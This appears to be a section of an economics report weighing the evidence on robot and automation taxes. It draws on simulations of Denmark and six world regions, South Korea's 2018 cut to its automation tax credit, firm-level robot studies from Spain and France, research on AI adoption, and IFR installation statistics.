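Denmark, with fewer than six million people, is too small to affect the price of robots. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) modeled the Danish economy using official records that link firms, workers and robots, then simulated a 30% tax on the cost of adopting robots, starting in 2019. One version of the tax lasted ten years and the other was permanent.

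Without a tax, 58% of Danish manufacturers would have robots by 2029. The share would be 53% under the permanent tax and 50% under the temporary one, which leads firms to put off buying robots until it ends. The delay makes the temporary tax a wasteful way to raise money. It costs firms and workers about 141 for every 100 of revenue, compared with about 109 for the permanent tax. This counts against the declining tax that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, although a tax of 7% gives firms much less reason to wait than one of 30%.

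Under either tax, workers as a whole lose the equivalent of about 0.9% of one year's GDP, before counting what the government does with the revenue. Production workers in manufacturing, whom the tax would be meant to help, together gain 0.01% to 0.02% of GDP. Humlum calculates that the tax improves workers' welfare only if these production workers are given 50 to 100 times the weight of the average worker. The government could use the revenue to make all workers better off, but manufacturing firms bear nearly the whole burden of the tax.

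That is the reverse of Zodrow and Mieszkowski's result, in which the owners of capital escape the tax entirely. In Humlum's model, the number of manufacturing firms is fixed and each makes its own product, so firms earn profits that they cannot move abroad. Humlum warns that workers would lose more if the tax put firms out of business. The model also leaves out most of the trade effects that opponents fear. Denmark imports materials and equipment and exports finished goods to pay for them, but its manufacturers compete for customers only with one another, not with German or Chinese firms that sell the same goods without paying the tax.

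### When one region automates and another holds back

Unless only low-skill households count, automating is a dominant strategy in Tyers and Zhou's simulations, meaning that a region does best to automate whatever the others do. Automating can be the best choice even when rivals are not a threat, as in this model.

The six regions are the United States, the EU, Japan, China, Australia and the rest of the world. Each has low-skill, skilled and capital-owning households. Goods and savings move between regions, and savings flow toward regions with better returns. When a region starts an automation drive, the share of its value added that goes to low-skill workers falls by 30% over two decades, and capital receives the difference.

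Tyers and Zhou assume that automation changes who earns income without raising the combined productivity of workers and capital. They base this on the preceding decades, when productivity grew slowly even though new technology was visibly spreading. The economies in their model still grow, because capital earns more, investment rises and more income goes to people who save a lot of it.

If only the United States automates, its real GDP rises by 11.3%. The purchasing power of capital-owning households rises by 28.5%, while that of low-skill households falls by 11.1%. An automation drive in the EU has similar effects on Europeans. China gains much more from its own drive, with GDP up 35%. Low-skill wages there fall by 11.2%, but the purchasing power of low-skill households rises by 3.9%.

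Regions that do not automate also gain. When the United States automates alone, purchasing power in the EU rises by about 5% for every type of household. When the EU automates alone, Americans gain about 1.4%. The automating region's real exchange rate falls (by 16.3% in the American case), which makes its goods cheaper for everyone else. Its extra savings also lower interest rates around the world. Tyers and Zhou found no advantage in automating first.

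In this model, a region that refuses to automate gives up a large gain but loses nothing to its rivals. Ricardo's country that rejects machines also lost by its own choice, but it ended up trading on worse terms, whereas this region trades on better ones. The region does lose relative position, since its GDP hardly grows while the other region's rises by more than a tenth. That would matter a great deal to a government that cares mainly about power. Tyers and Zhou (2024), in *Tech wars*, say that the motives for technology drives come mainly from political and defense competition.

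If automation does raise productivity, a region gains more by automating and loses more by holding back, and its low-skill workers may gain too. The assumption that automation does not raise productivity fit the years after 2000 better than it may fit AI. The model may also understate the sales a region loses by holding back. It assumes that each region makes a single product that others cannot copy exactly, so buyers can never fully replace its exports.

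The growth depends on capital owners saving much of their extra income. In Gasteiger and Prettner's model, where people save out of wages, automation leads to stagnation instead. Tyers and Zhou describe their simulations as "numerical theory", and the exact percentages deserve little trust. A 2022 revision and *Tech wars* both keep the main conclusions. In the revision, Tyers and Zhou again found that automation is expansionary even when it only shifts income toward capital.

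Tyers and Zhou also studied redistribution after a smaller automation drive in the advanced regions and China. A government tops up low-skill workers' pay enough to keep inequality from rising, and funds this with a higher tax on either consumption or capital income. The capital income tax has to rise by about 15 percentage points, which would be enough to test the claim that a country's rivals gain when it taxes mobile capital.

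With this method of financing, raising the capital income tax in one region slightly reduces total welfare in the others. An increase in the EU lowers total welfare in the United States by 0.2%, and a US increase has the same effect on the EU. In the region that raises the tax, total welfare falls by 0.5% for the United States and 6.6% for China, but rises by 2.1% for the EU. However, a general tax on capital income is not an automation tax, because it does not raise the cost of robots relative to other equipment. The results are therefore more relevant to sharing the gains from automation than to slowing it down.

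### Why the results differ

The five models differ most in what can move abroad, and this largely decides who pays.

| Model | Who taxes | Can sales move abroad? | Can capital move abroad? | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zodrow and Mieszkowski | One small place | Not modeled | Freely | Landowners (workers in later versions) |
| Leone | The EU | Yes | No | Non-routine workers in the EU, and households elsewhere |
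| Adachi | The United States | Yes | No | Firms that use robots |
| Humlum | Denmark | No | No | Manufacturing firms |
| Tyers and Zhou | One region or several | Yes | In part | Capital owners, when the tax is on capital income |

Leone and Adachi both allow trade and tax robots at similar rates, 5% and 6%, but the tax cuts output by 2.4% in Leone's model and barely changes national income in Adachi's. The results differ mainly because wages follow the price of robots more closely in Leone's model, where routine workers are interchangeable with robots and their wages must match the robots' price. Adachi estimated how readily robots replace workers from the prices of Japanese robots and the wages of American workers in 324 occupations. When robots become 1% cheaper relative to workers, the number of robots per worker rises by about 3% in production and transport jobs and by about 1% in most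 others.

Adachi's estimate deserves more weight for the industrial robots used so far, because it is based on observed prices and wages. Leone's assumption would be more realistic for a technology that could do almost any routine task at a known price, as AI may do in office work. In that case, a tax would help workers' pay far more but also hurt exports far more.

The two papers also disagree about whether foreign sellers absorb part of a robot tax. In Adachi's model, robot makers charge less when American demand falls, while in Leone's they leave the market or raise their margins. Both could happen at once, since a large buyer with several competing suppliers is more likely to push the price down than a small market served by only two or three companies. Neither result is based on data from an actual robot tax.

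Manufacturers cannot move factories in any of the three models that describe robots in detail. All capital can move in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, and some can in Tyers and Zhou's, but neither model includes robots that a government could tax separately. A model with both mobile capital and a separate robot tax would probably show larger losses than Humlum's for a country that taxes robots alone, since a company with plants in several countries could shift production to one without the tax. The size of the difference would depend on how strongly investment responds to taxes, which economists have measured directly.

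None of these models can show a country losing its lead in advanced technology. Tyers and Zhou give every region the same kind of automation, and robot makers in Leone's model do not invent new products. Leone points out that if a tax led robot makers to invent less, the supply of robots would shrink further and the effects would be larger than estimated.

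## Natural experiments with tax credits for automation

Economists have no actual robot tax to study, so they study the tax breaks that governments give firms for buying automated equipment. South Korea reduced one in 2018, and the press called the cut a robot tax.

### What South Korea changed

South Korea created its credit for automated equipment in 2002, partly to help its firms compete abroad. A firm that bought eligible equipment subtracted a percentage of the price from its corporate tax bill. It could still deduct the full cost from its taxable profits over the following years, as usual. Besides robots, the credit covered equipment such as computer-controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses, chip-making equipment and high-speed machines for spinning fibers.

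The percentage depended on the size of the firm. The 2018 reform lowered it by two points for every firm that did not count as small:

| Size of firm | Credit in 2017 | Credit in 2018 | Net price of a $100,000 machine in 2017 | Net price in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | $93,000 | $93,000 |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | $95,000 | $97,000 |
| Large | 3% | 1% | $97,000 | $99,000 |

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the reform. A later version is the first chapter of Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026). In the team's example, a medium-sized firm earns $400,000 before tax, owes $96,000 in tax (24%) before the credit, and spends $100,000 on automated equipment. It pays $91,000 in tax under the old credit and $93,000 under the new one.

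To count as small, a firm had to be independent of any larger group, with assets below 500 billion won and annual sales below a limit that ranged from 80 to 150 billion won by industry (very roughly $70 million to $140 million). The credit rate therefore fell by two percentage points for a fifty-employee workshop that belonged to a conglomerate, but did not change for an independent workshop of the same size.

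ITIF writes in its summary of the study that the credit fell "from 7 percent to 3 percent for large firms." Large firms' rate actually fell from 3% to 1%, while small firms kept their 7% rate. The error doubles the size of the cut, which makes the response to it look more reasonable than it was. ITIF's president gave the correct rates in his 2025 article for The Korea Times.

The label "robot tax" goes back to 2017, when The Korea Times quoted an unnamed industry source who said the cut was not a direct tax on robots but could be seen as a similar kind of policy. The government, which took office in May 2017 after the previous president's impeachment, made the cut as part of its effort to reduce inequality and withdraw tax breaks from large corporations. CFE (2022), a Korean free-market think tank, calls the robot-tax reading a misunderstanding because the government was trimming tax breaks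 in general.

The credit also remained a subsidy. Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach used tax returns to study the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024). Braun reports that they found manufacturers still claimed about $430 million through the credit in 2019, more than through all other investment credits combined.

### Fewer robots, and more workers at some firms

Braun and her co-authors use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar unaffected group. They first compared new robot installations in Korean industries with those in the same Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021, using data from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. After the reform, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than the comparison with Japan would predict. The chapter's introduction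 gives the figure as 28%, which ITIF repeats.

They then compared Korean industries where many firms lost part of the credit with those where few did. Installations in the most exposed industries fell by about 76% relative to the least exposed.

Their third comparison uses individual firms' accounts, which do not record robots, so the team measured all investment in fixed assets, including buildings and software. They paired firms that lost part of the credit with firms that did not, matching them on industry, age, assets, staff costs and past investment. Investment by the affected firms fell by about 3% of total assets relative to the others.

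According to the paper's abstract, "affected firms increased employment," but the average increase in the full text is 2%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. ITIF reports this correctly. The increase is statistically significant only at firms that could easily raise money, which the team identified by size and age. These firms employed about 4% more people after the reform, but their total staff costs barely rose, so the new workers were probably paid less than the existing ones.

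Kang, Lee and Quach found a similar result by comparing firms on either side of the sales limits. Among firms with sales of 50 to 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8% and earnings per worker fell. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, cite research on the Korean credit as suggesting that cutting it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. That may be true, since the cut saves the government money, but if earnings per worker fell, total wages rose by a smaller percentage than employment.

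### A 2% price rise and a 28% fall

The reform raised the net price of a machine by about 2%. If that alone cut robot purchases by 28%, each 1% increase in price cut purchases by about 13%. Adachi estimated about 3% for American production and transport jobs. In Leone's model of a European tax, the figure is close to 1%.

Part of the gap arises because Adachi and Leone measure how many robots firms own, while the Korean figures count how many they buy each year, which changes much more. Suppose firms own 100 robots and buy 15 a year, mostly to replace old ones. If a 2% price rise makes them want 6 fewer robots, and they adjust over four years, they will buy 1.5 fewer each year, a drop of 10%. That is still only about a third of the estimated fall.

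Braun and her co-authors defend their estimate by citing a 2023 study by Sebastian Eichfelder and colleagues, which found that investment fell by 17% to 20% when a government ended a rule that let firms deduct an extra 40% of an asset's cost upfront. Braun's team calculates that such a rule would be worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine in Korea, close to the $2,000 that the reform took away. A 28% fall is therefore not unheard of, but it is about 50% larger than the fall Eichfelder's team found.

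The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 3% to one of about 50%. When the team instead estimated the change in the number of robots, it found a fall of 547 robots a year per industry, which is not statistically significant. A true fall of around 10% would fit both the data and the small change in price.

The other results are harder to reconcile with a two-point cut. A fall of 76% in the most exposed industries would require a price response several times larger still. The investment figures also look too large. Kang, Lee and Quach found that almost 25% of large firms used the credit, so most affected firms probably lost nothing. If a quarter of them reacted, each would have had to cut investment by about 11% of its assets a year to produce the average fall of 3% of assets, but the average firm in the sample invests only 6% of its assets a year.

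Nearly all the fall in investment came from firms with less access to finance. Braun and her co-authors suggest that losing part of the credit left these firms short of cash. But a firm that spends 6% of its assets on eligible equipment loses only 0.12% of its assets when the credit falls by two points. These firms cut investment by more than 5% of their assets, over forty times that loss. When the team kept only the firms that reported employment, about 80% of the sample, the average fall in investment also shrank to 1.7% of assets and was no longer statistically significant.

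Braun and her co-authors argue that the reform, as part of a broader change in policy, probably also changed what firms expected the government to do next. A company that saw the cut as the first of several tax increases might have postponed a new production line even if it never claimed the credit. If so, a very small robot tax could also deter more investment than its rate implies. But the Korean data cannot separate this reaction from the effects of the other measures the government took at the same time.

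### The other reforms of 2018

Several of those measures affected the same firms. The government cut research credits for large firms and raised the corporate tax rate on the largest profits. It also reduced the credit for safety equipment by two percentage points, the same cut it made to the automation credit. Each of these changes would have discouraged investment by larger firms even if the automation credit had not changed.

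To account for the higher corporate tax rate, the team dropped firms with operating profits above 300 billion won from the firm-level comparison. They could not do this with the robot data, which count installations by industry. Jeong and Jo's *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* found that adoption of robots and AI in Korean manufacturing is concentrated in large electronics and car firms. The robot results therefore depend heavily on companies whose tax rate also rose, while the firm-level results exclude many of the biggest robot buyers, so the two sets of results support each other less than they seem to.

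Korea's minimum wage also rose sharply, from 53% of the median wage in 2017 to 63% in 2019, and Doh, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *The economic effects of a rapid increase in the minimum wage* that the speed of the rise was largely unexpected. Higher labor costs make robots more attractive, so the increase should have raised Korean installations relative to Japan's. The comparison with Japan may therefore understate the effect of the credit.

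Among Korean firms, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Small independent firms are likely to employ more people at or near the minimum wage than firms that belong to large groups. If the small firms responded to a higher minimum wage by cutting jobs or buying machines, the affected firms would appear to have hired more and invested less by comparison, even if they had changed nothing. This could account for some of the 4% rise in employment.

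### Japan as a comparison

Japan is a reasonable comparison because it has a similar income per person and uses robots heavily in the same industries. Robot installations in the two countries also followed similar trends before 2018, which is the usual check on this method.

But the method measures only the gap between the two countries. If Korean installations fell by 20% while Japanese installations rose by 11%, the estimate would be a 28% fall. Braun and her co-authors describe Japanese installations as volatile, so a few strong years in Japan could account for part of the result.

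The timing also raises doubts about whether the credit cut was the main cause. The study reports that Korean installations began to fall sharply in 2017, the year the government announced the reform. The old rates still applied that year, so firms that knew their credit would shrink in January had a reason to buy early. If the cut had been the main cause, purchases should have risen in 2017 and dropped in 2018. The earlier decline suggests that something else was already under way, such as the end of a round of factory building by a few electronics firms.

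The reform probably reduced robot purchases, since every version of the estimate shows a decline, but the price change cannot account for most of a 28% fall.

### Did firms that lost the credit do better?

The result most favorable to an automation tax is that, after the reform, firms with good access to finance increased their sales and gross profit by about 6%, and their operating profit by about 19%, relative to similar firms that kept the full credit. Braun and her co-authors conclude that the credit had led these firms to buy too many machines, and that cutting it shifted money to better uses. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo make the same argument about the American tax code.

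A credit of this size could not have wasted that much money. A 5% credit might lead a firm to buy a machine that would otherwise lose money, but only if the loss is less than about 5% of the price. The average firm in the sample has assets of 70 billion won, invests about 4.2 billion a year and earns a gross profit of 13.2 billion. Even if it lost 5% on everything it bought, the waste would be 210 million won a year, or 1.6% of gross profit. The estimated gain in gross profit is more than three times as large.

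The team also tried to show directly that the change in investment caused the gains, using instrumental variables to isolate the part of that change that the reform produced. But total investment by the firms with good access to finance hardly changed after the reform, so there was almost nothing to isolate. A standard measure of the instrument's strength was 0.19, and economists usually want it above 10. The team's explanation is that these firms bought fewer robots and more of other things. This is possible, but it can't be checked because the accounts do not separate robots from other equipment.

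Across all affected firms, sales rose by about 1% relative to other firms, with a margin of error that rules out a fall of more than about 2.5%. This is some evidence against a large loss of business at this tax rate, although opponents of a robot tax would expect sales to fall.

Braun and her co-authors caution that the gains may be specific to South Korea, which already had more robots per worker than any other country. Where firms have automated less, an additional machine is likely to be more useful, so discouraging it would cost more.

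### What became of the credit

South Korea did not go on to tax robots. In 2021 the government merged its separate equipment credits into a single "integrated investment tax credit," which it has continued to expand. The Ministry of Finance and Economy's *조세특례제한법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2026), a draft amendment to the rules on special tax treatment, extends the credit to factories that make electrical steel and equipment for environmentally friendly ships, and to "smart" safety monitoring systems.

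Lee Jae Myung, now South Korea's president, revived the idea of a tax by proposing one on AI and robots when he led the opposition. He argued that "purchasing power must be preserved" if people lose their jobs. In the same article for The Korea Times, Atkinson and Kim called instead for an investment credit of 10% for ordinary firms of every size and 25% for technologies that the government considers strategic.

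### Countries that made automation cheaper

Japan introduced a tax credit for equipment that raises productivity. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) studied the credit using newly collected records of robots in individual firms, and found that firms that qualified adopted more robots than they otherwise would have. Employment and sales also rose in the one to three years after a firm adopted robots.

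The Japanese finding on jobs may not contradict the Korean evidence, in which some firms hired more people when automation became more expensive. The Japanese finding compares firms before and after they bought robots, whatever their reason for buying them. Firms often buy robots because orders are growing, and those firms would probably have hired people anyway. The comparison doesn't isolate the tax credit's effect on jobs, which could be different because firms that buy a robot only when a credit makes it cheaper may be growing more slowly than the rest.

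Both findings could also be true. Cheaper robots may replace some workers, but they also lower a firm's costs, which may bring in enough new orders for the firm to hire more people than it replaced. In Korea, the firms that hired more were those that could easily pay for a different way of producing. Firms with less access to finance did not hire more people to replace the machines they no longer bought.

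Finland subsidized new technology directly. Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri studied the subsidy in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022). As Braun summarizes their findings, firms used the new technology to make new kinds of products instead of replacing workers who made the old ones. Taxing such equipment would do little to protect existing jobs and might leave the country without the new products. The case for a robot tax depends on machines doing work that people would otherwise do, which was mostly not true in the Finnish firms.

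The American rule that lets firms deduct equipment costs early covers most equipment, not just robots. Zwick and Mahon estimate that firms respond strongly to it, and that firms with less access to finance respond 1.5 to 2.6 times as strongly as others. Investment in Korea followed the same pattern, though the amounts are hard to believe. A tax on automation would therefore probably fall hardest on young and small firms unless it exempted them, as the Korean reform exempted firms below its size limits.

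All of these studies compare one group of firms, industries or products with another, so it is difficult to work out the effect on a whole country. If a tax break leads firms to buy more of the eligible equipment and less of everything else, the difference between the two will be larger than the increase in total investment. Similarly, if orders moved from Korean firms that lost part of the credit to small Korean firms that kept it, the first group's accounts would show a loss, but the country would have lost nothing.

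### What the reform can show about exports

Braun and her co-authors did not measure exports or market share, and their sales figures combine domestic and foreign sales. The results from Japan cover robots, employment and total sales, and those from Kang, Lee and Quach cover robots, jobs and pay. The American estimates cover investment, and the Finnish finding covers what firms produced. None of these findings covers a country's sales in foreign markets, even though South Korea created its credit partly to improve them.

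Even export records might not settle the matter. If automation made up 5% of exporters' costs and the trade elasticity were 5, a 2.1% increase in the price of automation would cut exports by only about 0.5%. The margin of error on the Korean sales figures is about plus or minus 3.5%, so a 0.5% loss would be too small to detect. If the Korean estimates had shown a large fall in exports, the other reforms of 2018 would have been a more likely cause than the change in the credit.

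*Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (ITIF, 2026) warns that slower adoption of automation can shift investment and production to countries where firms can raise productivity faster. Braun and her co-authors could not test this directly, because they used the accounts of each Korean company without its foreign subsidiaries. If a company had responded to the reform by building its next plant in Vietnam, they would have recorded lower investment in Korea but not the new plant. Still, the shortfall they found was mostly at smaller and younger firms, which are less likely to have factories abroad. Larger and older firms kept investing in Korea at about the same rate as before.

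## What firms and industries gain by automating

An automation tax raises a firm's costs because the firm pays tax on the machines it still buys and loses the savings from those it no longer buys. The government can return the tax revenue to firms or households, but it can't return the lost savings. The country's loss therefore depends on how much the machines firms didn't buy would have saved. The best evidence on that comes from firms and industries that did automate.

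*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) estimates that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 17 countries, the figure ITIF cites. Growing industries often buy robots anyway, so Graetz and Michaels predicted how many robots an industry would add from the tasks it involves, since robots are much better at some tasks than others.

The gain comes to about 5% over the 14 years to 2007. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and equipment, also rose, and the prices of the goods fell. Total employment did not fall significantly, but the share of low-skilled workers did.

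This is good evidence about competitiveness in the sense of productivity and real income, but weaker evidence about foreign sales. Lower prices make goods easier to sell abroad, but they also pass part of the savings to foreign customers. The 5% gain comes from all the robots together, so if a tax had prevented a tenth of them, the loss by 2007 would have been about 0.5%, or less if firms gave up their least useful robots first.

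### Firms that bought robots in Spain and France

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) follows Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. According to the working paper, firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20–25% within four years and employed about 10% more people, so output per worker rose by roughly 9–14%. Labor's share of their costs fell by 5–7 percentage points.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found something similar in France. They identified robot buyers from a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. Over the five years, their value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs) grew about 20% more than other firms' did, and their hours of work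 grew 11% more. Value added per hour rose by about 10%.

These figures give a workshop the same weight as a car maker. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the gain in value added fell to 9% and the gain per hour to 4%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Total factor productivity showed no gain. The weighted figures matter more for a country's competitiveness because large firms account for most production and exports.

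### Better firms automate first

Adopters may also have grown faster for reasons unrelated to robots. Koch and colleagues found that firms that were already doing better were more likely to adopt them. Exporters were also more likely to adopt robots, according to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, a summary of the research, because they can spread the gains over more customers. Programming a robot to weld 10,000 parts costs about as much as programming it to weld a million.

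In France, 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer.

To allow for this, the Spanish study uses difference-in-differences and gives more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters beforehand. This removes differences that appear in the records, such as size and past productivity. It cannot remove the effect of a large new order, which would lead a firm both to buy robots and to grow. In France, controlling for firms' size, equipment per worker and share of production workers reduced the estimated gain in value added from 20% to 17%, and in hours from 11% to 9%. Further controls might reduce these estimates more.

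Robots were far from randomly allocated in both studies, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller than the estimates. Because of this selection, the firms in these studies are also the ones a modest tax would be least likely to deter.

### Business taken from competitors

Acemoglu and colleagues also measured what happened to the adopters' competitors. For example, two furniture makers might both get most of their sales from wooden tables, while one also sells metal shelves in a market where many firms use robots. If the shelf seller does worse than the other firm, its competitors' robots are a likely reason.

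A rise of 10 percentage points in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with an estimated 2.5% fall in the firm's own employment. Its value added fell by 2.1%, though that estimate could easily be due to chance. When a fifth of an industry adopts robots, the average in the sample, the adopters' expansion raises industry employment by 0.7%, while their competitors' losses lower it by 3.9%. The net effect is a 3.2% fall in hours worked across the industry.

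That total is uncertain. In an earlier version, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the fall at 1.6%, with a margin of error that included zero. Neither figure includes jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries.

The same calculation for value added gives a gain of about 1.6% from the adopters and a loss of about 3.3% at their French competitors. Those competitors should have lost less than the adopters gained if the adopters had won their new business mostly from foreign firms. They appear to have lost more, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The estimates may also partly reflect falling prices or weak demand in the markets where large firms automate.

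The closest thing to direct evidence on foreign sales is an appendix on export prices, which covers 6,614 exporters, 372 of them with robots. Exporters that adopted robots cut their export prices by 1% to 6% relative to other exporters, depending on how the economists weighted the firms. With a trade elasticity of 5, even a 1% cut would raise exports by about 5%. However, the export-weighted estimate, the most relevant one here, has a margin of error about twice its size.

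### From firms to countries

The argument from rivalry fits the French results well when applied to competition between firms. A company that automates lowers its costs and takes customers from a company that did not. The same happens between countries only if the company that loses the customers is foreign.

Suppose French firms supply 80% of the French market for some product, and a company that automates takes sales from its competitors in proportion to their size. If it gains €10 million in sales, €8 million comes from other French firms and €2 million from foreign firms. In a world market where French firms make 10% of sales, €9 million would come from foreign firms. An automation tax therefore puts more national sales at risk in a globally traded product like aircraft parts than in a locally sold one like bread, even if robots are equally useful in making both.

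A national tax would also apply to every firm in the country. In the French data, firms without robots lost sales mostly because some of their French competitors had them. If a tax kept robots out of every French firm, none would lose sales to another French firm for that reason, though all might lose some to German firms.

Unlike a company, a country that loses sales in one industry can recover them in others as its currency or wages fall. So the French result applies to countries to the extent that the competitors are foreign, the robots a country did not adopt would have cut costs a lot, and displaced workers and capital have no equally productive use at home. If those workers and capital can be used as productively elsewhere in the country, it can lose sales in one industry without becoming much poorer.

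### Robots that save a lot and robots that save a little

The appendix by Acemoglu and colleagues contains a model that separates valuable automation from the kind that barely pays. When a firm gives machines a larger share of its tasks, the percentage change in its employment is

(σ − 1) × π × Δθ − Δθ / (1 − θ) + m.

Here θ is the share of tasks that machines already do, and Δθ is the increase in that share. The saving π is the logarithm of the ratio of a task's cost when a worker does it to its cost when a machine does it. The elasticity σ measures how readily customers switch between firms, and m covers whatever affects all firms in the industry alike, such as wages. The first term is the extra work from new sales, and the second is the work that machines take over.

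Suppose machines do 30% of a firm's tasks, the firm automates another 1% of its tasks, and σ is 5. If machines cost half as much as workers, the firm's sales rise by 2.8% relative to competitors, and its employment rises by 1.3%. If machines are only 5% cheaper, sales rise by 0.2%, and employment falls by 1.2%. Employment stays the same when machines are about 30% cheaper.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technology for automation that replaces workers but saves little money. It does the most damage to jobs for the least gain in competitiveness, and it is the kind that a modest tax deters. A firm facing a 5% tax gives up only the machines that would have saved it less than 5% of their price. The average gain from robots in Spain or France therefore greatly overstates what such a tax would cost, because that average includes the most profitable robots.

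The cost could be larger for two reasons. A firm that cannot tell in advance which machines will be profitable may pass up some good ones. And if other firms benefit too, as ITIF expects, a machine could be valuable to the country even if its owner barely profits from it. The French competitors are some evidence against this, since they shrank even though they were well placed to copy what the adopters learned. But knowledge may take more than five years to spread, and it may help firms in other industries.

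South Korean firms may have already made the easy savings from robots. Studies have found that Korean firms adopting AI became more productive, while those adopting robots did not. One likely reason is that Korean factories already had so many robots, whereas AI was new to most firms. This would also help explain why the Korean tax credit could shrink in 2018 without a measurable fall in sales.

### Robots and trade with poorer countries

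Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) compared local labor markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Employment did worse than elsewhere in Mexico in places that specialized in industries where American factories were adding robots quickly, partly because these places exported less to the United States.

Opponents of robot taxes have this mechanism in mind, with Mexico as the country without robots. But Faber compared Mexican regions with one another, so he could not tell whether Mexico as a whole exported less than it would have without American robots. Demand from a richer, more productive United States might have raised exports from every Mexican region.

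In *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (2023), Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries, especially parts. A car factory that makes more cars needs more wiring and seat covers, even if robots do the welding. These industries' sales to poorer countries rose by about twice as much as their purchases.

So a rich country that limits its use of robots would probably export less to poorer ones, as the rivalry argument predicts, though its poorer suppliers would also lose business. These studies offer little evidence on trade between countries with similar wages, such as Germany and Japan, where a cost difference might shift more orders.

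### AI adoption and productivity

Findings on AI are more mixed than findings on robots. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used census data on American manufacturers and found that productivity fell by 1.3 percentage points on average after firms adopted AI. The fall was far larger once they corrected for the tendency of better firms to adopt first. Early adopters did better later. The economists call this pattern a J-curve, in which a firm first bears the cost of reorganizing its work around the new tool and benefits only afterwards.

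Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that AI raised output per worker in European firms by 4%, mostly in medium and large firms, with no fall in employment. They matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption of AI to predict adoption by the European ones. This reduces the risk of crediting AI with gains that strong firms would have made anyway.

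Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect from it on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. These surveys and accounts mostly describe the AI tools of 2025 and earlier, which could do much less than current ones.

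A token tax would affect these firms differently. If a firm spends 1% of its revenue on AI and becomes 4% more productive, a 10% tax costs it 0.1% of revenue and gives it no reason to stop using AI. A firm that has seen no benefit might well stop. The country would lose little today if it did, but if the J-curve is right, some of those firms are in the costly early phase and would have gained later. The possible loss of those gains is a better argument against taxing AI early than any current productivity figure.

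### Robots in the five largest markets

Opponents of automation taxes often point to how quickly other countries, above all China, are adopting robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives the number of robots that factories installed in 2025. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* (2026), a Spanish trade press report, gives IFR's figures for robot density, the number of robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

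| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Density in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

Chinese factories installed 59% of the 603,000 robots added worldwide, but they have fewer than half as many per worker as factories in Japan or Germany. China's export success therefore owes less to robots than its share of installations would lead one to expect. However, the average can hide large differences between factories. A new car plant near Shanghai may be as automated as any in Germany, while a rural workshop has no robots.

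Robot densities are also less reliable than they look. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world for 2023. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* (2026) ranked it 22nd for 2024, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers, and attributes the drop to IFR's switch to new Chinese employment data. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in one year, probably also because the data changed, since Korean factories were still installing about as many robots as before.

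Robot density depends heavily on what a country makes. South Korea leads partly because it specializes in electronics and cars, the two industries that buy the most robots. Slovenia had more robots per worker than the United States in 2024 but is a much poorer country. A ranking by density therefore can't show which countries gained most from automation.

IFR credits a national robotics strategy for China's rise. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) quotes IFR's president, Jane Heffner, as saying that the strategy began ten years ago, and reports that labor shortages in an aging population are expected to keep demand growing. Provinces and cities have also paid factories part of the price of their robots. IFR represents robot makers, who benefit from such programs, and offers no estimate of how many robots China would have bought without them. Despite this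 support, installations in 2025 fell by 92% in Chinese textile factories and by 37% in food and beverage factories, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

If one country subsidized robots and another taxed them, the gap in costs between their manufacturers would widen. A European factory that paid 105 for a robot would pay 17% more than a Chinese factory that paid 90. If robots made up 2% of total costs, this would add about 0.3% to the cost of the European product and, with a trade elasticity of 5, cut European exports by a little under 2%. The Chinese subsidy would cause part of that loss even without a European tax.

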